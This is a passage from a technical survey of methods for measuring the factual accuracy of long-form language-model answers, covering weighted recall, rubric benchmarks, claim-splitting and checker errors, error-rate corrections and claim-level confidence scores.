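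Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) apply weights only to recall in *Beyond Precision*. They object to F1@K because the behaviour of other models can't show how many facts a good answer needs. Their software retrieves documents about the question, extracts a list of reference facts and asks a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. It rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, and the formula is then:

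Weighted recall = importance of the facts covered / importance of all reference facts

Suppose there are three reference facts about Orwell, with importance scores of 2, 1 and 0.5. An answer that includes only the first has an unweighted recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 57%. A fact with the lowest rating on both scales does not affect the score.

The researchers tested six models, most of them small, on biographies, LongFact prompts and a third set of long-form tasks. The models covered the most important fact, or the top five, better than the full list. When there was only one reference fact, ranking by salience worked about as well as the combined rating, which suggests that models usually mention the most prominent fact about a subject. Relevance mattered more for longer lists.

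Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models are much better at precision than at recall. Their unweighted results support this for biographies and for the third set, where GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33% and a recall of 7%. On LongFact, however, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Precision was also low, with no model exceeding 15% on biographies, whereas ChatGPT scored 58% with FActScore three years earlier. The most likely reason is that the retrieved documents did not cover most of what the models wrote, since every model's claims were labelled "not supported" far more often than "contradicted". Precision figures from two metrics are not comparable unless both use the same evidence.

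All three metrics use language models to determine which claims are important. None of the three studies surveyed readers about which claims they would rely on, so it is unclear whether the weights match what matters to them.

### GAMUT and the structure of a good answer

Weighted metrics still treat an answer as a list of separate facts. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues at Meta argue in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) that such a list misrepresents most good answers. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is essential, so a list of required facts would penalise answers for harmless omissions. If someone asks how a pot is glazed, the steps have to come in the right order, but the list would pass an answer that reversed them.

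Language models grade more consistently when they answer narrow questions than when they give an overall grade for all these requirements. GAMUT, the team's benchmark, therefore describes a good answer in two stages. A language model first drafts an outline made up of five kinds of item: single facts, lists that need every entry, lists that need only a certain number of entries, ordered processes, and relationships between things. Fixed rules then turn the outline into simple checks, and people revise those checks.

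For an essential list of seven dishes, the rules might produce one essential check, "mention at least two of the following", and seven less important checks, one for each dish. A process gets a check for each step and another for their order. Each check belongs to one of three tiers, which count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the final score.

A judging model decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. The score for each tier is:

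Tier score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missed + 2 × contradicted)

An answer that meets five of six checks scores 0.83 if it doesn't address the sixth and 0.43 if it contradicts it. A model should therefore address the sixth only if it is at least 71% sure of being right. Under F1@K, a claim could be worth adding even if it is more likely to be wrong than right.

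The benchmark has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, with about 15 checks per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. It missed 29% of the checks and contradicted only 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted under 3% but came third because it missed 39%. Part of the difficulty was recognising the object in the photograph. When the researchers named the object in the question instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.7%.

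The choice of judge hardly affected the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models in the same order, and their scores for each model were within two points of each other. A smaller judge was more lenient but produced a similar order.

Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the questions need something beyond single facts, and take this as evidence that a flat list would be wrong for nearly all of them. The figure probably overstates the case, because the team chose questions that call for several paragraphs and instructed the drafting model to set out partial lists and sequences in full. The 98% also includes lists in which every item is required, which a flat list of facts handles well. The stronger evidence is that 86% of the questions have a list from which the answer needs only some items.

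Unlike FActScore, GAMUT also doesn't measure precision. The judge looks for the facts in the checks and ignores most of the rest of the answer, so naming a dish that isn't on the list doesn't change the score, even if the model invented the dish. A high score therefore shows that an answer is fairly complete, but not that all its claims are true.

### True claims that add up to a false account

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give an example in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the same events suggest that Amy provoked the violence. A metric that checks each event separately would still score this summary as fully accurate.

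To measure how often this happens, the researchers built MontageLie, a set of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. For each summary, GPT-4o-mini listed the events in order, the researchers shuffled the list, and the model wrote a fluent account of the events in the new order. They made four false versions of each summary, from heavily shuffled to almost unchanged. In a sample of 200, people judged that nearly all the false versions changed the meaning but kept the events intact.

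FActScore separated true summaries from false ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Splitting the text into claims had removed the information needed to check it. The best existing method, which used GPT-4o-mini to grade each summary as a whole, reached only 0.64.

The researchers' own metric, DoveScore, puts some of that information back. It separates events from descriptions, checks both, and then compares the order of the correct events in the summary with their order in the source:

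DoveScore = share of events × event precision × order score + share of descriptions × description precision

The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. Suppose a summary contains six events and four descriptions, all correct, but 5 of the 15 event pairs are reversed. Its order score is 0.67 and its DoveScore is 0.80, while its FActScore would be 1.

DoveScore's AUROC was 0.65, a large improvement on FActScore's but only one point better than asking the same model to grade the whole text. All the models in the test were small or are now old, and a current model might do much better at either task.

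Splitting an answer into claims can lose the links between facts as well as their order. Song and colleagues discuss the statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation without learning whether they were connected. Reports and analyses contain many such statements, and their conclusions often depend more on the links than on the facts. Keeping the link inside the claim avoids this problem, but the claim is then longer and a search is less likely to settle it.

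### Comparing models and judging one document

These metrics were designed mainly to compare models, so they average scores over many documents. Suppose the precision of a model's documents has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average over 183 biographies would then be accurate to within about 3 points, which is enough to separate ChatGPT from InstructGPT. But if the scores followed a bell curve, about a third of the individual biographies would be more than 20 points above or below the average.

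The variation also follows patterns that an average doesn't show. In the test by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's precision fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so its overall score of 58% described neither group well. Precision was also lower towards the end of each biography, perhaps because models put familiar facts first and one error leads to others.

Results for one kind of request may not carry over to another. GPT-4o had the highest average VeriScore of the 16 models Song and colleagues tested across six kinds of prompt. But on the prompts people had typed into ChatGPT, it scored 51.5, while a Mistral model with only 7 billion parameters scored 54.8. Each figure comes from just 50 answers, so the difference could be noise, but someone choosing a model for everyday questions would learn little from GPT-4o's lead in the average.

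A reader could instead run one of these metrics on the document they are reading. VeriScore cost about $2.60 per answer with the commercial models that Song and colleagues first used, and a later version that runs on open models is much cheaper. But the software has to check every claim before it can produce a grade, so it could also give the reader a list of the claims with a label on each, which is more useful than the grade.

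## Errors in extracting and checking claims

The metrics in the previous section all start from a list of labelled claims. One program extracts the claims and another labels them. Mistakes by either program change the score, even though the document stays the same.

### Splitting the same text in different ways

The Orwell biography contains one mistake, but its precision depends on how the text is split into claims. Splitting it into eight claims, one of them false, gives a precision of 0.875. If the splitter separated the novel from its date, it would list "Orwell published *Nineteen Eighty-Four*", which is true, and "*Nineteen Eighty-Four* came out in 1948", which is false. Precision would then rise to 8 out of 9, or 0.89. If the splitter instead listed the wrong date twice in different words, precision would fall to 7 out of 9, or 0.78.

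Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, using biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models. They split every biography into claims using seven methods and ran FActScore on each set of claims. The table shows five of the seven methods.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that match the original sentence | FActScore |
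|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.2 | 98% | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 94% | 33.8% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 97% | 35.3% |
| PredPatt, a grammar-based program | 33.2 | 86% | 24.1% |
| The researchers' own prompt | 43.5 | 96% | 33.0% |

PredPatt's low score comes at least partly from bad claims. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", which no Wikipedia article is likely to state. The other four scores are within 2.3 points of one another, although the number of claims more than doubles across those methods. Average precision therefore depends fairly little on how finely a competent splitter cuts the text. But at the same precision of 33%, the finest method would produce about twice as many false claims as the coarsest.

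The splitter can also change which model scores higher. GPT-4 scored 2.9 points above ChatGPT when the researchers' own prompt split the text, but 1.2 points below ChatGPT when PredPatt did.

Medical advice is harder to split into claims than a biography because it is full of conditions and recommendations. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) split 300 answers to patients' questions. A language model had written the answers by expanding doctors' replies on Reddit. FActScore's splitter extracted 28.6 claims per answer, and VeriScore's extracted 3.9.

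The researchers inspected the claims from three of the answers. Only 14 of the 75 claims from FActScore's splitter were valid, compared with 9 of 10 from VeriScore's. Some of the invalid claims left out a condition. In one answer, the patient's doctors might recommend a specialist if certain tests were rare, but the splitter extracted "The tests are rare." A checker that rejected this claim would penalise the answer for a statement it didn't contain. VeriScore's splitter had the opposite problem, extracting no claims from 15% of the 300 answers. Three answers are too few to establish error rates, but the sevenfold difference in the number of claims comes from the full set.

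Precision is undefined for an answer with no claims, so the metric needs a rule for scoring such answers. The choice of rule can greatly change a model's score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods for training models to be more accurate and graded the resulting models with VeriScore. One model had learned to reply in a word or two, and many of its replies to general factual requests contained no claims. Its average precision was 10% when those replies were counted as zero and 78% when they were excluded.

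The study also found that VeriScore's splitter is unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same responses, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Some lists included bare song titles as claims, or the same fact in several wordings. Others included true statements that had nothing to do with the request but still counted toward the score. For example, one model's response to a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez was a statement that it had no information, followed by a description of what garden designers do. For the models that wrote full answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests. These drops are probably too large, because two annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals.

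### When the splitter changes a claim

A splitter can also hide an error by correcting it. *DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of decomposition, gives the example of a splitter that replaces a wrong birth date with the right one. The checker then confirms a claim that the document never made. A language model that has learned the publication date of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* could likewise correct the date when splitting the Orwell biography, which would raise the biography's precision from 0.875 to 1.

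Wanner, Ebner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. This removes invented claims, but it doesn't help when the software has corrected an error while extracting a claim. If the software discards the corrected date, seven true claims remain and precision is still 1. The software has to restore the original wording to catch the error.

Such changes may be rare when a good model splits simple text. Two of the researchers working with Bouchard and colleagues compared 410 claims with their 15 source responses, which were biographies and answers about science and geography. One claim misstated the response, 13 were unclear on their own, and three claims in the responses had not been extracted. The contrast with the medical answers suggests that a splitter needs testing on the kind of document it will handle.

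### How checking errors change a document score

Two numbers describe how well a checker works. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims that it accepts. If *e* is the true share of false claims, the share of claims that the checker flags is:

Share flagged = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

In the earlier example of a report with 40 claims, each with a 2% chance of being false, a checker with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or 6.5%, of the claims on average. The first term is the share of claims that are false and correctly flagged, and the second is the share that are true but flagged by mistake.

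| Quantity | True value | Value according to the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 98% | 93.5% |
| False claims per report | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Reports with at least one false claim | 55% | 93% |

Only about 0.64 of the 2.6 flags, or one in four, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because the report has many more true claims than false ones.

The last row assumes that flags are independent. If they are, a report with at least one flag has a 58% chance of containing an error, only slightly above the 55% for all reports. The absence of flags is more informative, since 84% of reports without flags are free of errors, but only 7% of reports have no flags.

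Splitting a text more finely makes a false alarm more likely. With a checker that has 95% specificity, an answer made up entirely of true claims has a 77% chance of at least one false alarm if the splitter finds 28.6 claims, and an 18% chance if it finds 3.9. These claim counts are the averages that the two splitters produced from the same medical answers.

The checker also understates the differences between models. With these settings, it flags 8% of claims for a model that gets 4% wrong and 6.5% for a model that gets 2% wrong, so the second model appears to make only 19% fewer errors when it actually makes half as many. The checker would flag 5% of claims even for a model that made no errors, which is more than the 4.5% error rate OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's grader must therefore have had a specificity above 95% on those claims.

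The same checker works better on text with more errors. If 20% of claims are false, it flags 20% of claims, because it misses as many false claims as it wrongly flags true ones. Four in five of its flags are correct. Testing a checker on a weak model's output can therefore make its flags look far more trustworthy than they would be on a strong model's output.

### What audits of checkers have found

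In the reproducibility study by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers judged 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. VeriScore had accepted half of these claims and rejected the other half. The researchers gave the same verdict on 203 claims, only 78% of those they both judged. VeriScore matched their verdict on 84% of the 203, with a match rate of 97% for the claims it had accepted but only 65% for those it had rejected. The 203 were probably easier to judge than the claims on which the researchers disagreed.

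The mistakes mostly make models look worse than they are. The untrained model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 27.6 claims per biography, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0, or 43%. If the audit's two rates held for all these claims, about 62% would actually be supported. This estimate is rough because the audit also covered other models and requests.

Many of the wrong rejections probably occur because the search fails to find the right page and VeriScore gives unconfirmed claims the same label as false ones. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote full answers. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Two of the trained models also went from scoring slightly below the untrained model to scoring above it.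 In this study, changing the evidence affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

A fixed set of authoritative documents should make checking easier. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European heart guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim in the answers with passages from the guidelines. The researchers ran the system three times with each of four search settings and audited all 606 claims that it flagged in the first round of checking.

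Only 284 of the checker's flags (47%) were real errors. Another 235 were checker mistakes, and the rest were claims that another source supported or that followed a different edition of the guidelines. With a given search setting, a single run caught 36% to 41% of the confirmed errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%, so the same answer could get a different score each time.

A doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the software's verdicts. After weighting for how they had chosen the claims, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). They had also used GPT-5.4 as a second judge. It disagreed with the checker on 11 of the 100 claims, and 3 of those were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. Disagreement between two checkers therefore looks like a good way to choose claims for human review,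 although 11 claims is a very small sample. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so a judge from another company might catch mistakes that GPT-5.4 both makes and accepts.

The two audits together give a rough estimate of the checker's accuracy. A 3.2% error rate among the 14,274 accepted claims means the checker missed about 452 errors. It caught 284, so its sensitivity is about 39%, with a confidence interval of 23% to 75%. Its specificity is about 98%. Even a careful audit can leave sensitivity very uncertain, because errors are rare among accepted claims and finding them takes a lot of reading.

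The system also rewrote the claims it flagged. The researchers report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure counts only errors that the checker still flagged at the end. It leaves out the 452 errors that the checker missed, about one for every four answers. The rewriting itself introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers.

### Research reports

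Claims in research reports are harder to check than dates or drug thresholds. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note that one report may contain hundreds of claims and that a single claim can take hours to verify. They asked specialists with PhD-level training to check AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers already knew the correct labels for some of the claims.

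The specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden test claims correctly. About four in five claims contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. The low score therefore mainly reflects planted errors that the specialists missed.

In three further rounds, the specialists reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers and could change their own labels. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. In these reviews, a correct AI verdict led a specialist to fix a wrong label in 22.4% of cases, and an incorrect verdict led a specialist to abandon a correct label in 2.8%. People seem to be much better at judging a specific argument about a claim than at finding the evidence themselves.

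Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues used the revised labels to compare checkers, all running on GPT-4.1. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

| Checker | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 77% | 37% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 41% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 77% | 88% |

All three checkers catch a similar share of the unsupported claims, but the older ones do badly because they reject most of the supported claims. They look for short passages in search results, but the evidence for a research claim is often scattered through a long paper. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. With GPT-5, its accuracy rose to 87.2%.

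The comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval somewhat, because versions of it proposed many of the label changes that the specialists reviewed. DeepFact-Eval is also expensive, at $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cuts the total to about $63 but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

### Ratings of whole answers

Researchers sometimes compare a document score with people's ratings of whole answers instead of using claim labels, as Ning and colleagues did for their weighted metric. This test is sound only if the ratings reflect how many errors an answer contains.

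In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied error detection in chatbot answers to medical questions. Annotators rated each answer's accuracy on a three-point scale, then looked for errors in each section, usually a paragraph or list item. GPT-5 also searched for errors. When the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5 about a section, medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed it.

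The correlation between an answer's average rating and its share of sections with errors was −0.39. It would be near −1 if ratings closely followed errors. Most answers that had at least three sections and got the top rating from every annotator contained at least one section with an error. A document score that measured the share of faulty sections perfectly would therefore look mediocre if researchers judged it against these ratings.

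Part of the mismatch may be reasonable. An annotator can give a good rating to an answer with several trivial errors, while the share of faulty sections counts trivial and dangerous errors equally. A three-point scale on which few answers get a low rating also limits how strong the correlation can be. But even when reading section by section, each annotator found only about 20% of the errors in the final reference labels. Some of the missed errors were serious. The medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgments on the sections sent for review.

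Only 2% of GPT-5's flags were correct when judged against sections on which all the annotators agreed, but 90% were correct against the labels that included the experts' decisions.

The second figure is more credible, but it isn't a neutral measure of GPT-5's accuracy because GPT-5 helped choose which sections the experts saw, and the experts read its comments before deciding. The experts also counted some missing information and faulty citations as errors, which the annotators' instructions had left out. Pairs of medical experts reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67%. A document score can't be shown to be more accurate than the labels used to test it.

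### Correcting a score for the checker's errors

If the checker's sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula for the share flagged can be turned around to estimate the true error rate:

e = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 40-claim reports, (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) recovers the true rate of 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the checker's accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same relationship between true and observed rates.

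When errors are rare, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. Assuming 94% instead of 95% lowers the estimate from 2% to 0.7%, and assuming 96% raises it to 3.3%. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 claims that people have correctly labelled as true.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is for a weak checker. For VeriScore on research reports, the denominator is only about 0.14, so any error in the share of claims flagged becomes about seven times larger after correction. Anyone who uses the same correction for several models must also assume that the checker is equally accurate on all of them.

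The formula works for averages over many documents but can give impossible results for a single one. If the checker flags one claim in a 40-claim report, the corrected error rate is −3.3%. For a single report, it makes more sense to treat each flagged claim as having a 25% chance of being false and each unflagged claim as having a 0.4% chance. The expected number of false claims in the 40-claim report is then about 0.4 with one flag and about 0.9 with three.

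*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a study of an offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, shows how a correction can go wrong in practice. Ren gave three models the right guideline passages for 2,989 questions and tested each model with three prompts. A program called Lynx flagged answers that seemed to go beyond the passages or contradict them, and GPT-5 then removed the false alarms. The largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, with the most detailed prompt, had the lowest rate of genuine errors among the nine combinations of model and prompt, at 0.97% of answers.

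That figure leaves out errors that Lynx missed. To account for them, Ren had GPT-5 judge 50 of the answers Lynx had passed for each combination and applied the resulting error rate to the rest. The estimate for the same Qwen answers rose to 96.0%, the highest of the nine.

Ren attributes the reversal to answer length. GPT-5 counted any medical statement missing from the three passages as unsupported, even if it was sound advice, and Qwen wrote the longest answers. Judging whole answers adds to the effect, because one such statement fails the whole answer, however long it is. Lynx may also have missed more real errors in long answers, which would make the 0.97% too low. To settle the matter, someone with medical training would have to check whether the extra statements were true. A larger sample would not help, because GPT-5 would apply the same strict rule to every answer.

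## Estimating claim scores and combining them

Without outside evidence, a claim score must come from the behaviour of the model that wrote the document. The main methods use resampled answers, new questions about single claims, the probabilities of individual words, or the model's stated confidence.

### Support from resampled answers

The claim scores in the Orwell table came from counting how many new answers to the same question contained each claim. A finer method passes each new answer, together with the claim, to a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small program that judges whether one text implies another. The NLI model returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the answer entails the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither. With m resampled answers, the claim's score is:

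Entailment score = (1/m) × Σ P(answer *j* entails the claim)

Take the false claim in the Orwell biography, that he published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in 1948, and five resampled answers. The probabilities are invented.

| Resampled answer | Entails | Contradicts | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1948 as the year of publication | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Lists the novel with the date 1948 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
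| Mentions its publication in 1948 in passing | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Dates the novel to June 1949 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Names the novel but gives no date | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The entailment score is (0.97 + 0.96 + 0.95 + 0.02 + 0.10) / 5, or 0.60. Two variants are more lenient. Averaging 1 minus the probability of contradiction gives a non-contradiction score of 0.79. Dropping the neutral column and averaging entailment / (entailment + contradiction) gives 0.73.

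The variants differ mainly in how they score answers that don't mention a claim. The last answer, which doesn't mention the date, contributes 0.10 to the entailment average but 0.95 to the non-contradiction average. An omission is hard to interpret because the omitted claim may be false, or true but minor.

A few resampled answers are enough. Bouchard and colleagues found that using three instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, and that using more than five usually added less than 0.01.

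### Position in a graph

A graph-based score also reflects which other claims appear in the same answers. The software splits all the answers into claims, merges duplicates, and draws a line between each claim and every answer that entails it. Closeness centrality then measures how near a claim is to everything else in the graph:

Closeness = smallest possible total distance / actual total distance

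Suppose there are five answers and nine distinct claims. At best, a claim is one step from each answer and two steps from each of the other eight claims, for a total of 21 steps. A claim in three answers might be one step from those three, three steps from the other two answers, and two steps from every other claim. Its total is 25, so its score is 21/25, or 0.84. A claim in only one answer might have a total of 37, which gives a score of 0.57.

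Simple counting would score these two claims 0.6 and 0.2. Closeness ranks them in the same order but on a different scale, so a developer can't treat either score as a probability without testing it on labelled claims.

### Questions about single claims

Another approach takes the claim out of the document. Long-form semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns each claim into a question and has the model answer it several times. The software groups answers with the same meaning. If pₖ is the share of answers in group *k*:

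Semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

For the Orwell claim, the question might be "When did *Nineteen Eighty-Four* come out?" If five of six answers give 1949 and one gives 1948, the entropy is 0.45. Six different answers would give the maximum, 1.79. The score is therefore 1 − 0.45/1.79 = 0.75.

The false claim gets this high score because the answers agree with one another. In the version that Bouchard and colleagues tested, the software never compares the answers with the claim itself. Bakman and colleagues added this comparison and gave a claim the highest possible uncertainty if a new answer didn't match it. In their tests on long answers from two small models, this generally worked better than applying the same uncertainty methods directly to the claims. Averaging over five questions per claim helped further, but the methods still did worse than on short trivia answers.

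Many claims don't convert into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model that knows this could give a different correct answer each time someone asks for her profession. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids that problem but reveals the answer.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

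A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) pools these values into one confidence score using functions such as mean probability, perplexity or entropy. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, use the geometric mean for models that reveal their token probabilities:

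Token score = exp((1/T) × Σ ln p(token *t*))

T is the number of tokens in the claim. If a claim has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.98 and a year with a probability of 0.30, the score is 0.87. Averaging keeps the score high even though the claim's truth depends on the year. Perplexity is 1 divided by this score, so it has the same weakness.

Prompting the model to rate how likely each claim is to be true takes the least compute. Bouchard and colleagues gave the model each claim and had it choose one of six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". A model can also output a confidence score as it writes each claim. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) averages this score with the fraction of three resampled answers that agree with the claim. A claim with a confidence score of 0.9 and agreement from one of the three answers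 would score 0.62.

### How the methods compare

Bouchard and colleagues published a comparison of most of these methods in February 2026. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick, all now well behind the best models. Each model wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, then responded to every prompt ten more times. Gemini-2.5-Flash split the responses into claims and graded them against Wikipedia. In a sample from four of the models, GPT-4o agreed with 89% to 92% of these grades.

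Between 65% and 79% of the claims were correct, depending on the model and the subject. The next table averages the results over the five models. In each cell, the first figure is for biographies and the second for science and geography. The last column gives the correlation between a document's mean claim score and its share of correct claims.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Document correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
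| Entailment by resampled answers | 0.77 / 0.69 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.67 / 0.27 |
| Non-contradiction by resampled answers | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.47 / 0.43 |
| Closeness in the graph | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.68 / 0.31 |
| Questions, scored by non-contradiction | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| Questions, scored by semantic entropy | 0.61 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.32 |
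| Stated confidence | 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.16 / 0.16 | Not reported |

Simple entailment ranks claims about as well as more elaborate methods. It had the highest AUROC in three of the ten combinations of model and subject, and came within 0.01 of the best method in the other seven. It also needs fewer extra model outputs. For a document with 25 claims, entailment needs 11, the graph method needs 31, and asking one question per claim with six answers each needs 176. Bouchard and colleagues recommend entailment as the default. Scoring whole sentences takes less computation but works less well, with no AUROC above 0.72.

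Calibration was weaker. The ECE of the entailment score ranged from 0.10 to 0.17, which means that scores differed from the observed frequency by 10 to 17 percentage points on average. The calibration of the stated confidences varied widely between models. On science and geography questions, their ECE was 0.06 for Llama-4 and 0.28 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

The document-level results are harder to interpret. On science and geography, the entailment score's correlation fell to 0.27, and for Llama-4 it was only 0.09. The question-based non-contradiction score was close to useless for ranking claims on these subjects but had the highest average correlation for documents.

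This can happen because averaging removes differences between claims within a document and keeps only differences between documents. The prompts probably mattered too, because a model asked for some facts about a mountain can pick different ones each time, so a low average entailment score may reflect variety rather than error. The non-contradiction score hardly penalises claims that the resampled answers omit, and it lost much less between the two subjects, which fits this explanation.

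The scores can also help edit a document. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini-2.5-Flash biographies, precision rose from 72% to about 90%. By those figures, the filter removed about 82% of the false claims and 38% of the true ones.

### IUQ and invented life stories

Resampled answers can repeat a mistake and so add support to a false claim. In an example from *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B described Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, as an Irish architect, then added a firm, a tower and two awards to fit. All 11 claims were false, but three of the five resampled answers also called him an architect, so that claim got a support score of 0.60.

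Fan and colleagues had the model answer questions about each claim in a separate session. When they asked for Byrne's profession, one answer was "architect" and two were "civil engineer". The model then estimated how much each answer contradicted the biography's claims up to that point, at 0.5, 1 and 1. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average of these estimates, or 0.17. IUQ lowers the claim's score accordingly and carries part of the penalty over to later claims, since claims that follow a wrong profession are likely to be invented too.

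They tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 LongFact topics. These are the average AUROCs.

| Method | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |
| Closeness in the graph | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Entailment by resampled answers | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Perplexity (five models) | 0.620 | 0.552 |

IUQ's gain over plain entailment is consistent but small, and on biographies by GPT-4o it did no better than the graph method. Fan and colleagues also compared the new answers with the claims that came after the one in question, which shouldn't reveal whether the model had invented that claim to fit the earlier text. The average AUROC on biographies was still 0.846, so about two fifths of the gain over entailment seems to come from having any extra contradiction check, and the rest from checking against the earlier text. IUQ uses 47% more tokens than the graph method.

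The published formula for uncertainty multiplies support by accumulated unfaithfulness, so a claim with more support would count as more uncertain. In the worked example, unfaithfulness is instead a reason to lower the support score, so the experiments probably used a different formula. Fan and colleagues report no calibration figures.

### CURE and trained confidence

*Think Through Uncertainty* presents CURE, which trains a model to attach a confidence to every claim as it writes. The main experiments used the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers first trained the model on the format. They then built pairs of outputs that made the same claims with different confidences, and trained the model to prefer the output whose confidences fit the facts. After that, they rewarded it for making correct claims, excluding the confidence figures from that reward.

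The order of training for accuracy and calibration matters. When both were rewarded together, about 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true. Most claims were becoming correct during training, so uniformly high confidence earned a good reward.

CURE raised the share of correct claims from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Its AUROC on FactBench, a set of everyday requests, was 0.667, compared with 0.541 for the original model's token probabilities. On biographies, its AUROC was slightly lower than the original's (0.676 compared with 0.691). CURE also raised the FactBench AUROC of a second small model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.512 to 0.661.

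CURE's confidences are still poor probabilities. On FactBench, 84.4% of its claims were correct and its Brier score was 0.195. Giving every claim a confidence of 0.844 would have scored better, at 0.132. On biographies, a constant confidence set the same way would have scored 0.225, against CURE's 0.268. The researchers object that such measures can reward a model for predicting the average, so they prefer AUROC. Their argument is fair if the aim is to drop the weakest claims, but a document score that adds or multiplies the confidences needs the values themselves to be right.

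### Rules for combining claim scores

Two invented documents, each with ten claims and a mean claim score of 0.90, show what each combination rule does. Every claim in the uniform document scores 0.90, while the uneven document has nine claims that score 0.99 and one that scores 0.09.

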